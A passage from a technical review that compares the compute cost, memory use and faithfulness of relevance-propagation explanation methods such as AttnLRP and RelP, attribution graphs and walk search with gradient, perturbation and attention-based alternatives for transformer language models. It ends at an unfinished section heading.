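The extra arithmetic of the γ-rule accounts for part of the gap. By the earlier count, a direct implementation needs 4.5 times as many matrix products as a gradient. Even if AttnLRP used such an implementation in every linear layer, its other rules and software overhead would still have to account for a factor of about two. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a smaller gap, with AttnLRP taking about five times as long as gradients on the same type of model.

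Some of the γ-rule's arithmetic may be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues set γ to 130 in the convolution that processes the image patches, which is close to the positive-only rule. In the linear layers, they set it to 0.001, which boosts the favoured contributions by only 0.1%. That is nearly the ε-rule, except where contributions almost cancel, and a modified gradient computes the ε-rule with no extra matrix products. Using the slower γ-rule only in the convolution might therefore give similar heatmaps at close to the speed of a gradient, though it would need to match the faithfulness score of 1.46.

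## What does it cost to explain many outputs or internal connections?

The computation described so far explains one target. A single relevance pass gives the relevance of every input token and neuron for that target. Explaining each word of a long answer separately, or finding how much relevance went from one particular neuron to another, takes more passes, in some cases far more than anyone could run.

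### Several targets in one pass

Once the forward pass has fixed the activations, starting the backward pass from two logits at once gives each input the sum of the relevance it would receive in two separate passes. Starting from the difference between two logits gives each input the corresponding difference in relevance, so explaining why a model preferred "are" to "is" takes only one backward pass.

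The small network from the first section shows how a sum can hide information. Suppose it has a second output, 2h₂ − 3h₁, which equals 5 for the same input.

| Target | Value | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Second output | 5 | −2 | 7 |
| Sum of both | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The summed explanation makes the two inputs look equally important, although each output depends mostly on a different one. Similarly, a summed heatmap for a long answer can show which parts of a passage the answer depends on, but not which parts each word of the answer depends on.

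*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a sum of this kind, the total of the five highest logits, to study how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A neuron that raised the logit for "Austin" and lowered the logit for "Texas" by the same amount would get a relevance of zero if both words were among the five.

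Separate explanations for the words of an answer can share one forward pass, because a transformer computes the logits for every position at once. Each target still needs its own backward pass. In the example model shaped like Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 tokens of text of which the last 200 are the answer, the forward pass takes 64 trillion operations and each AttnLRP pass takes 73 trillion. A summed explanation takes 137 trillion operations, and 200 separate ones take about 14,700 trillion. At 100 trillion operations per second, the summed explanation takes 1.4 seconds and the separate ones take nearly two and a half minutes. Checkpointing nearly doubles the longer time unless several targets share each recomputation.

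### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how relevance moves inside the model. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, each node is a hidden state, meaning one token's list of numbers after one block. Each edge gives the relevance that a hidden state hands down to another in an earlier layer. An ordinary pass only gives the total that arrives at each node, so the method needs further passes to separate the edges:

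1. Run one forward and one backward pass for the original target, and store the gradient at every hidden state.
2. Pick a hidden state in the upper layer. Multiply its activations by the stored gradients, treat the gradients as constants, and add up the products. The sum is the new target.
3. Run a backward pass from this target to the lower layer, and multiply the activations there by the new gradients. The total for each token is the weight of one edge.
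4. Repeat for the other hidden states in the upper layer.

The backward passes use AttnLRP through a modified gradient. Each pass gives all the edges below one hidden state, so n hidden states need n passes. A pass between neighbouring layers crosses only one block, so a graph of all neighbouring layers takes about as much arithmetic as n complete backward passes. The arithmetic in each pass also grows with the input, so the total grows at least with the square of the input length.

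Batching reduces the number of passes. The program makes B copies of the lower layer's hidden states, runs them forward together, and starts the relevance from a different token in each copy. One backward pass then handles B targets, so n targets need n/B passes, rounded up, instead of n. With 1,508 targets and B = 8, that is 189 passes. Memory use grows in proportion to B. In principle the copies aren't necessary, since all the targets use the same activations.

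The researchers timed the method on one A100 GPU with Qwen3-0.6B:

| Input tokens | B = 1 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.26 s, 3.5 MB | 0.08 s, 14 MB | 0.05 s, 28 MB | 0.02 s, 56 MB |
| 252 | 1.26 s, 14 MB | 0.25 s, 54 MB | 0.14 s, 107 MB | 0.09 s, 215 MB |
| 754 | 2.63 s, 42 MB | 1.02 s, 165 MB | 0.77 s, 327 MB | 0.63 s, 644 MB |
| 1,508 | 6.23 s, 89 MB | 3.08 s, 333 MB | 2.67 s, 649 MB | 3.45 s, 1,290 MB |

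The memory figures must exclude the model's weights, which take about 1.2 GB on their own.

Batching helps much less on longer inputs. With B = 16, the shortest input runs 13 times as fast, but the longest runs only 1.8 times as fast, and B = 8 is faster for the longest input. Assuming every token was a target, the first column implies that a pass with one target took between 3.5 and 5 milliseconds at every length, so the GPU probably spent most of that time starting operations. Batching removes this overhead but not the arithmetic, and on a long input a few targets are enough to keep the GPU busy.

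With B = 8, models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights all took 0.04 seconds at 63 tokens. At 1,508 tokens, the time rose from 2.4 seconds for the smallest model to 13.3 seconds for the largest, and the memory rose from 648 to 2,228 MB. Both grew more slowly than model size, although the paper describes them as roughly proportional to it. The largest model has 13 times as many weights as the smallest, but took 5.5 times as long and used 3.4 times as much memory.

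The timings cover only inputs much shorter than the GAIA2 prompts, which average 12,374 tokens. At that length, a complete graph would need 1,547 passes per pair of layers, even with B = 8. To save passes, the program skips hidden states with a relevance between −0.01 and 0.01. It also keeps only the largest edges, which together carry 85% of the relevance between two layers. This makes the graph easier to read but doesn't save any passes.

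Most users won't need a graph for every failure, because the input heatmap alone explained most of the mistakes on three of the four benchmarks. Graphs helped explain some of the others. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of the opening brackets, although the heatmap showed strong relevance in favour of the brackets. The graph showed that the evidence for the brackets moved ahead at layer 16, but contributions from "First" at layers 18, 20 and 23 then outweighed it.

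Many of the mathematics mistakes remained unexplained even with a graph. In one, the model chose the wrong digit while working out 1.0175 to the 20th power. The researchers think explaining such errors requires a graph of individual neurons. That would take far more computation, because each hidden state in Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 numbers.

### Relevance patching

An attribution graph explains the activations that a model actually had, while activation patching measures the effect of replacing them, with one forward pass for each replacement. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, testing the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output in each block at every position of a 15-token prompt would take 1,620 forward passes for each pair of prompts.

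Relevance patching (RelP), the method of Jafari and colleagues, estimates all of these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Run the original prompt and the altered prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run a relevance pass on the original prompt, and find the coefficient ρ that turns each activation into its relevance. With a modified gradient, ρ is the gradient itself.
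3. For each component, estimate the effect as

effect ≈ (altered activation − original activation) · ρ

and add up the results over the component's numbers. An older method, attribution patching, follows the same steps with ordinary gradients and needs the same number of passes.

Ordinary gradients are accurate for small changes, but replacing one activation with another can be a large change. Suppose SiLU's input is 2 in the original run and 0 in the altered run, so its output falls from 1.76 to 0. The ordinary gradient predicts a change of −2.18, while the LRP coefficient of 0.88 predicts the correct −1.76. The gradient is more accurate for a smaller change in input, from 2 to 1. It predicts −1.09 and LRP predicts −0.88, while the true change is −1.03. LRP coefficients therefore don't always improve on gradients, and tests are needed to show whether they help.

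Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on the 100 prompt pairs described in the first section. Their overview of propagation rules includes constant attention, and the earlier sections on attention described RelP as using it. However, the paper's appendix shows that they used no attention rule in any of the eight models. They held normalisation factors constant, passed relevance unchanged through activation functions, and used the half rule for gates. The results therefore don't show whether constant attention helps or hurts.

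The table gives the correlation with the measured effects, rounded to two decimals, first for ordinary gradients and then for RelP:

| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.75, 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.67, 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.74, 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.73, 0.90 |
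| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.87 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.68, 0.92 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.39, 0.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.23, 0.55 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was in GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956, but the gains for feed-forward outputs were large in most models. For attention outputs, ordinary gradients already scored above 0.87 in six of the eight models, which left little room for improvement.

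RelP's weakest results come from the largest model, Qwen2-7B. Even the highest of its three correlations there is only 0.62, which means that a straight-line fit accounts for less than 40% of the variation in the measured effects. Architecture can't be the only reason, because Qwen2-0.5B, from the same family, scored at least 0.92 on all three components. All the other models have fewer than 3 billion weights. On this evidence, RelP is a good substitute for patching in small models, but it's unclear how well it works in large ones, where patching takes the most computation.

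### Finding circuits with fewer passes

A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers often use integrated gradients to look for circuits, averaging the gradients at several points between the altered activation and the original one. This is usually more accurate than a single gradient but takes several times as many passes.

Jafari and colleagues compared the two methods on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They used features from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a layer's activations as a small number of active features. They used 300 sentences to find circuits and 100 others to test them. To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

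RelP's circuits did about as well as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and somewhat better when the circuits were made of single neurons. If each step takes a forward and a backward pass, integrated gradients takes as much computation as about 22 forward passes, including the two initial runs, compared with about 3 for RelP.

About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Arora and colleagues got much smaller neuron circuits from the larger Llama 3.1 8B by scoring the activations inside each feed-forward layer, just before its last weight matrix, instead of the layer's outputs. With integrated gradients, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With this change and RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the behaviour. RelP beat ten-step integrated gradients in almost every setting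 they tried, though not for autoencoder features of the residual stream. Unlike Jafari and colleagues, they held attention weights constant.

Arora and colleagues also traced connections between neurons. They kept only the 1,000 neurons with the highest relevance, which still left up to 500,000 pairs. One backward pass from a neuron gives its connections to all earlier neurons, so 1,000 passes cover every pair. Their program runs these passes one at a time, which they list as a limitation because it uses the hardware inefficiently. Batching could help, as it does with attribution graphs.

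Two neurons can be connected directly or through other neurons. Arora and colleagues isolated the direct connections by stopping gradients at the feed-forward layers between the two neurons. A circuit with about 100,000 direct connections kept more than 80% of the behaviour, and direct connections alone did better than direct and indirect connections together.

On the Dallas question, their method found 257 neurons with high relevance. The researchers picked out 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

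These results suggest making a shortlist with one pass that takes little compute, then running the exact tests only on that shortlist. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies RelP in this way to a grammar task in Pythia-1B. All 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and eight-step integrated gradients. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons.

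A shortlist of neurons becomes less reliable further down the ranking. The same study compared two versions of RelP that treat later feed-forward layers differently. The two versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. This may help explain why Li and Subramani found a rank correlation of just 0.36 between RelP and integrated gradients, because rank correlation covers the whole list.

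Even the neurons that LRP ranks highest can be wrong choices. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* looks for neurons that would make a model perform a task without examples. Testing every neuron exactly would take one forward pass per neuron, so the paper ranks them with an LRP-modified gradient. For English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, it tested a sample of the 16 neurons with the highest predicted effect, and some of these lowered the score of the correct word. The effects also did not grow in proportion to the size of the change, and changing two neurons at once could have a different effect from the two separate changes combined. The method therefore uses the ranking only as a starting point and refines the selection in up to 50 further steps.

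### Why whole paths are expensive

Attribution graphs and RelP deal with single components or single connections. Complete paths from input to output are harder to find because there are so many. Schnake and colleagues studied these paths, which they call walks, in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020). A graph neural network processes connected nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule, and each layer passes information between neighbouring nodes. A walk consists of one node from each layer.

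With M nodes and L layers, there can be M^(L+1) walks, so each added layer multiplies the number by M. In a transformer, the nodes are tokens. A model with 32 blocks and 512 tokens has about 5 · 10⁵¹ walks that end at the last token, even though causal attention excludes later tokens.

An ordinary relevance pass avoids this problem because it adds up all the relevance that arrives at a node and passes on the total, so it never separates the walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a form of message passing and finds the strongest walk by replacing the sum at each node with a maximum.

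Suppose relevance starts at token A in the top layer, and this token passes 0.6 of it to A and 0.4 to B in the middle layer. The middle A then passes 0.5 of its relevance to each token in the bottom layer, while the middle B passes 0.9 of its relevance to A and 0.1 to B.

| Walk, from top to bottom | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30 |
| A, A, B | 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30 |
| A, B, A | 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36 |
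| A, B, B | 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.04 |

The strongest walk goes through B, even though A has more relevance in the middle layer, so always following the most relevant node would miss it. Xiong and colleagues' search stores the best continuation for each middle node, 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, and then compares 0.6 · 0.5 with 0.4 · 0.9. Each layer requires about M² comparisons, so the work grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially.

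Negative shares and nodes with many neurons complicate the search in a real network. Because some shares are negative, the walk with the largest absolute relevance may count against the output, so the program collects further walks until it has enough positive ones. For walks between single neurons, the search is exact and takes time proportional to L · M² · N², where N is the number of neurons in a node. For walks between whole nodes, it has to sum over neurons and maximise over nodes at the same time, so Xiong and colleagues approximate the result by assuming that the neurons in a node divide their relevance in similar proportions.

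They measured these times on a laptop processor. The larger graph simulates an epidemic among 1,000 people, and the network has four layers:

| | Small graphs | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest walk | 0.003 s | 0.14 s |
| 25 strongest walks | 0.12 s | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 strongest walks | 2.6 s | 86 s |
| All walks, one by one | 16 s | more than 10¹¹ s |

The last figure is an estimate of more than 3,000 years. In this test, the approximation's five strongest walks still included the true chain of infection 94% of the time.

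The method may not transfer easily to language models. Xiong and colleagues write that it works for any feed-forward network, but the approximation was accurate only with the γ-rule at γ = 0.2 or more, and was poor at γ = 0. LRP on language models usually uses the ε-rule, which has no γ parameter.

### Relevance while the model is writing

Explaining each token during generation takes far more computation than generating it. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so it processes only one new token at a time. A relevance pass also has to go back through all the earlier tokens. With 1,000 tokens of context, the pass does about 1,000 times as much work with the weight matrices as the model does to produce the next token. The difference in time is smaller, because memory speed limits generation more than arithmetic does. Someone who only wants to explain a finished text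 can avoid much of this work by running one forward pass over the whole text.

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses relevance to change the next token, so it must compute relevance during generation. Models that answer questions about images or sounds sometimes rely too much on text and describe things that aren't there. Before each new token, the method adjusts the stored keys and values so that more relevance falls on the image or sound, then discards the adjustment. The method is called LIME but is unrelated to the older explanation method of the same name in the section on memory.

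The method has to calculate how relevance itself changes when the keys and values change. Relevance is already an activation times a gradient, so this requires the derivative of a gradient, and the program repeats the calculation for five or seven steps per token. The accuracy figures below are for questions about whether an object or sound is present:

| Model | Steps | Slowdown | Peak memory | Accuracy |
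|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (images) | none | 1 | 26.2 GB | 83.5% |
| | 5 | 6.7 | 34.8 GB | 88.8% |
| | 7 | 9.4 | 34.8 GB | 90.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B (sound) | none | 1 | 30.8 GB | 56.2% |
| | 5 | 6.6 | 33.8 GB | 61.5% |
| | 7 | 9.2 | 33.8 GB | 63.4% |

Each step adds about 1.3 times the normal generation time, but memory use stays the same regardless of the number of steps. The unmodified models produced only about three tokens per second, so the slowdown could be larger compared with a well-optimised system.

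The relevance signal seems to cause the gain. In a separate test on images that contained the object, the method raised accuracy from 83.2% to 90.4%. Pushing relevance toward random tokens instead left accuracy at 83.4%, and pushing it away from the image lowered accuracy to 82.7%. But MemVR, a method that doesn't use LRP, reached 88.5% on LLaVA with a 4% slowdown. It is almost as accurate as five steps of relevance optimisation, which make the model nearly seven times slower. The LRP method is therefore hard to justify on LLaVA unless the last two percentage points matter a great deal.

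### Relevance for every weight

LRP normally assigns relevance to activations. The researchers behind *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* assign it to the weights too, so that they can protect the ones that earlier tasks depend on when they train a model on a new task. In a linear layer, they give half the relevance to the inputs and half to the weights, apart from what the bias receives. For a layer with inputs P, weights W and outputs C,

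R(W) = ½ W ⊙ [Pᵀ · (R(C)/C)]

where ⊙ and the division work number by number. The product with Pᵀ is as large as the one that carries relevance down to the inputs. It has the same form as the weight-gradient product that an ordinary relevance pass skips. A forward pass and a relevance pass for all weights therefore take about six operations per weight per token instead of four, the same as a training step.

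Storing one relevance value for each weight takes as much memory as the weights themselves, or 13.5 GB for the example model at 16 bits. For every weight, the method averages the highest relevances across training examples, so a program must compute each example's relevances separately and can't save time by summing many examples into one pass.

The step that takes the most computation may come before any relevance pass. The method first trains a separate copy of the model on each task to find that task's important weights, then trains the final model on all the tasks in sequence, so each task needs two rounds of training. On a benchmark of seven tasks, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 42.0 with this method and 36.5 when trained on the tasks in sequence without protecting the important weights. The researchers name the added computation as the method's limitation but give no timings, and they don't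 report how the simpler methods would do with the same amount of computation.

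## Do other explanation methods offer better accuracy for the cost?

LRP assigns relevance to every input in one backward pass. Most other methods need many more passes, and a few need no backward pass. Some of the methods that need little compute come close to LRP's accuracy, at least on certain tasks.

### Counting the passes

Removing each token in turn takes one forward pass per token, plus one for the original text. AtMan, a variant for transformers, leaves the token in place and multiplies its comparison scores in attention by 1 − p to make other tokens attend to it less. But this moves every score toward zero, so it can increase attention to a token whose scores are negative. With p = 0.9, a score of 2 falls to 0.2, but a score of −2 rises to −0.2.

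KernelSHAP switches off random groups of inputs, records the output each time, and fits a linear model whose coefficients estimate each input's Shapley value. Achtibat and colleagues used 2,000 samples per explanation.

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad average many gradients to reduce noise. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the input. Integrated gradients takes m points on the line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

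Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

Achtibat and colleagues used 20 gradients for each method. The extra passes don't always change the result. In the small network from the first section, the gradient is 4 and −1 at every point on the line from a baseline of zero to the input, so integrated gradients gives 8 and −1, the same as gradient × input. In a transformer, however, attention and normalisation change the gradient along that line.

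Attention rollout needs no gradients. It averages the attention matrices of each layer's heads, adds an identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. The explanation is therefore the same for every output. Gradient-weighted rollout depends on the output being explained, because it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of that output with respect to the weight and keeps only the positive products.

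For the example model shaped like Llama 2 7B, the formulas from the section on time give these totals:

| Trillions of operations | Passes | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | 7 | 68 |
| Gradient × input, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 14 | 137 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1 forward, 1 backward | 14 | 141 |
| Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | 20 forward, 20 backward | 284 | 2,740 |
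| KernelSHAP | 2,000 forward | 14,100 | 128,000 |
| Removing each token, AtMan | 1 forward per token, plus 1 | 3,600 | 262,000 |

At 100 trillion operations per second, explaining 4,096 tokens takes 1.4 seconds with AttnLRP, 27 seconds with integrated gradients and 44 minutes with token removal. KernelSHAP needs less compute than token removal at this length only because its number of samples is fixed at 2,000, which is too few to determine 4,096 separate coefficients.

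Rollout also requires a lot of computation on long inputs, because multiplying the tables takes 2T³ operations per layer. At 32,768 tokens, that would be 2,250 trillion operations across all layers, more than twice the forward pass. Computing only the last token's row can avoid nearly all of this work.

### Time and memory on real hardware

Achtibat and colleagues timed AttnLRP against perturbation methods that need one pass per token. They explained single outputs of Llama 2 13B and 70B on four 40 GB A100 GPUs, using nine context lengths from 32 to 4,096 tokens. AttnLRP's speed advantage grew with context length, as expected from the number of passes each method needs. With checkpointing, AttnLRP needs the equivalent of about three forward passes at any length, while perturbation needs 32 for the shortest context and 4,096 for the longest. Gradient-weighted rollout took about as much time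 and memory as AttnLRP.

The benchmark used a batch size of 1, which favours AttnLRP on short inputs. By the earlier estimate, a GPU could process about seven perturbed copies of a 32-token text in nearly the same time as one, so all 32 copies would take about five runs. Batching wouldn't help much at 4,096 tokens, where one copy already keeps the GPU busy.

The energy costs in the benchmark are proportional to running time, since the researchers assumed 130 watts per GPU and $0.16 per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, four GPUs use about 8 cents of electricity an hour. Based on the operation counts, explaining one 4,096-token text with the 13B model would cost about 11 cents with perturbation and less than a hundredth of a cent with AttnLRP. The difference hardly matters for one text, but a million such explanations would cost about $114,000 with perturbation and $90 with AttnLRP.

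Perturbation needs less memory. It fitted the 70B model on the four GPUs even at 4,096 tokens, while AttnLRP needed more than the available 160 GB at long contexts. AttnLRP probably no longer has this limit, because LXT now supports flash attention. With flash attention and a checkpoint at every block, the activations of a model this size should take roughly 7 GB at 4,096 tokens, which fits in the 20 GB that the weights leave free.

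### Accuracy in the same study

The table's first three columns show faithfulness scores. In the two question-answering columns, the first number is top-1 accuracy and the second is overlap with the marked answer.

| | ViT-B-16 | Llama 2 7B, reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96, 0.72 | 0.94, 0.84 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.94, 0.53 |
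| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68, 0.44 | 0.10, 0.16 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86, 0.83 | 0.88, 0.80 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47, 0.24 | 0.05, 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.02, 0.08 |

More computation did not reliably improve accuracy. Integrated gradients takes 20 times as much computation as AttnLRP and scored less than half as high on Wikipedia text. SmoothGrad takes as much computation as integrated gradients and scored worse than random on the same text.

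Gradient-weighted rollout is the closest competitor to AttnLRP, with 90% of its score on Wikipedia and the same top-1 accuracy on Flan-T5-XL. It beat CP-LRP on Wikipedia (9.79 against 7.85) and in top-1 accuracy on Mixtral (0.91 against 0.50), so it's a serious alternative to LRP with constant attention on these two models. Its weakness is the overlap score. It can't assign negative relevance, and it spreads small positive amounts over much of the text. It also gives no scores for neurons outside attention.

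AtMan has the best overlap on Mixtral, 0.83 against AttnLRP's 0.72, but it failed on film reviews. It suppresses one token at a time, which works well when the answer is a few words but poorly on reviews, as with the leave-one-out effects in the earlier BERT tests.

The researchers ran KernelSHAP only on the image models because they thought it would take too much computation on large language models. They divided each image into about 100 regions and gave every pixel in a region the same score. This limits KernelSHAP's performance on tests that remove individual pixels. It still beat CP-LRP with the ε-rule on ViT-B-16 (4.71 against 2.53) and ViT-L-32 (4.90 against 4.07), though not on ViT-L-16. LRP's advantage over KernelSHAP on images therefore depends partly on the γ-rule.

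Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP, so their results are not neutral. They tuned SmoothGrad, AtMan and the rollout methods on part of the data, but left integrated gradients and KernelSHAP at the software's default settings. For AttnLRP, they searched for good values of γ on the image models.

Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients and SmoothGrad out of their grammar benchmark partly because both have settings that need tuning. Users normally don't know the right explanation, so they can't use it to choose those settings. The same objection applies to γ. ALTI-Logit needs no such tuning, but its lead on GPT-2 in that benchmark didn't carry over to Llama.

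### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Path Attribution*, describe a method that they also call Layer-wise Target Propagation. It works as follows:

1. Run the model once and store the activations.
2. Take the vector that the model multiplies by its final hidden state to get the target token's logit.
3. Carry this vector back through each feed-forward layer along two paths. One treats the gate as constant, and the other treats the gated quantity as constant and replaces SiLU with the ratio of its output to its input. Each path gets a weight of ½.
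4. Carry it back through attention along three paths, with a weight of ½ for the values and ¼ each for the queries and keys.
5. Multiply any token's embedding, or any component's output, by the vector that has arrived there. The result is its score.

With these weights, the method is AttnLRP in a different notation. Applying the half rule twice in attention sends ½ of the relevance to the values and ¼ each to the queries and keys, as in AttnLRP. Both methods use the same gate rule and treat normalisation factors as constants, and the softmax rule comes from Achtibat and colleagues. The vector in step 5 is the modified gradient from the section on faster computation. On models such as Llama, the two methods should therefore give the same token scores, apart from rounding.

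The paper compares its method with gradients, attention and other ways of splitting up the logit, but not with any version of LRP. Its results can thus serve as further evidence on AttnLRP. For each explanation, the researchers remove the top-ranked tokens, or keep only those, and measure the probability of the correct next token as a percentage of its original value. The total score is the area under the curve for keeping minus the area under the curve for removing. These are the totals for Llama 3.1 8B:

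| | Completing facts | Questions (SQuAD) | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Averaging the attention weights takes only a forward pass. It came within three points of the best score on questions but was far behind on facts and reviews.

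The methods rank differently on other models. With Llama 2 7B, average attention did better on film reviews (31.9 against 26.3). With Qwen3-4B, a method called DePass did better on facts (20.5 against 15.8). For ranking attention heads and neurons on the task of naming the receiver, a baseline that uses only the strength of each head's activation did better on both Llama 3.1 8B (92.9 against 86.9) and Qwen3-4B (82.5 against 54.9).

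The researchers also varied the path weights. Setting the weights for queries, keys and gates to zero turns the method into CP-LRP, so this experiment doubles as a test of constant attention and gates on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Film reviews (tokens) | Naming the receiver (components) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced weights (AttnLRP) | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| Attention constant | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| Gates constant | 26.2 | 45.0 |
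| Both constant (CP-LRP) | 27.4 | 30.0 |

The balanced setting scored 30.2 on film reviews in the main comparison but 38.3 in this table, so scores are comparable only within the table. CP-LRP loses 28% on the reviews, close to the 30% or so that Achtibat and colleagues measured on Llama 2 7B. It loses two thirds for internal components.

The half rule isn't always the best choice either. Sending 90% of the relevance through the gates raised the component score from 87.7 to 153.4 without any extra computation. Scores can exceed 100 because the correct answer becomes more probable when components that lower its probability are removed. On the film reviews, the best share for the gates was about 60%, and it gained less than one point. A user would have to tune the share for each purpose.

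The reported speed gain is relative to activation patching and DePass, which need more computation as the number of items they score grows. Explaining the SQuAD questions on Llama 3.1 8B took 129 seconds, while the other two methods each took about an hour and a half. On the short factual sentences, the gain was only threefold. Peak memory on SQuAD was 12% higher than for patching. These figures are not evidence of an advantage over AttnLRP, which needs the same two passes.

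### Reading attention during generation

The multi-layer attention consistency score (MACS) does without a backward pass. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, assume that an important input token gets strong attention in every layer. Each time the model writes a token, MACS does the following:

1. It reads the attention weights from the current position to every input token, and spreads any attention to earlier output evenly over the inputs.
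2. In each layer, it keeps the highest weight that any head gives to each input token.
3. It multiplies that weight by 0.8 and adds 0.2, so that one weak layer can't reduce the score to zero.
4. It multiplies the results from all the layers together.
5. It expresses each product as a number of standard deviations above or below the average.

Suppose a model has two layers, and one token's highest weights are 0.9 and 0.5 while another's are 0.7 and 0.7. Step 3 changes these to 0.92 and 0.60 for the first token, and 0.76 and 0.76 for the second. The products are 0.55 and 0.58, so the second token ranks higher because its attention is steadier, although both original pairs have the same sum.

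MACS doesn't use the values, the feed-forward layers or the target. It can't distinguish evidence for a word from evidence against it, and it gives the same explanation for "are" as for "is" at the same position.

Lan and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured accuracy on 350 SQuAD questions, and speed and memory on 70 news articles that the model had to summarise. The accuracy column shows how well each method ranks the words of the marked answer above the rest, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

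| | Peak memory | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16.1 GB | 7.46 | – |
| MACS | 18.0 GB | 5.69 | 0.601 |
| AttnLRP | 24.1 GB | 3.49 | 0.565 |
| AtMan | 16.3 GB | 1.66 | 0.315 |
| Attention rollout | 42.6 GB | 3.04 | 0.147 |

The figures for AtMan and rollout leave out the articles on which they ran out of memory or time.

The paper's abstract reports 22% less GPU memory and 30% less latency for MACS without naming a baseline. Both numbers match the differences between MACS and AttnLRP in percentage points. The paper says AttnLRP increases memory use by 33% and reduces speed by 53%, while MACS increases memory use by 11% and reduces speed by 23%. But it calculates each memory increase as a share of the larger total. Relative to the unmodified model's memory, which is the usual measure, AttnLRP adds 50% and MACS adds 12%. MACS uses 25% less memory and 39%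 less time per token than AttnLRP, so the abstract understates its advantage.

The accuracy result is less clear because the 95% intervals for MACS and AttnLRP overlap, and each question's score comes from whichever step of the generation ranked the answer best. A user who doesn't know the answer couldn't pick that step. Scoring the best step also puts AtMan at a disadvantage, because it produces only one explanation for the whole output. For MACS, the best step came before the model began to write the answer in 98% of cases, which suggests that the score reflects the model's search for the answer and not just its copying of it.

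In removal tests, AttnLRP did slightly better than MACS on all five measures, but every difference was within the margin of error. For example, on the measure that compares the model's new output with its original wording, AttnLRP scored 0.323 and MACS 0.315.

Lan and colleagues compared MACS with other methods only on question answering, where the answer is in the text and the model has to use attention to find it. Average attention nearly matched Layer-wise Target Propagation on this kind of task, but fell far behind it on film reviews with the same model. MACS may have the same weakness, but Lan and colleagues didn't test it on sentiment or on recalling facts. They also tested MACS on 200 images with a model that processes images, where it scored 0.602 for finding the labelled object, but they didn't compare it with any other method there.

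### Learning which components matter

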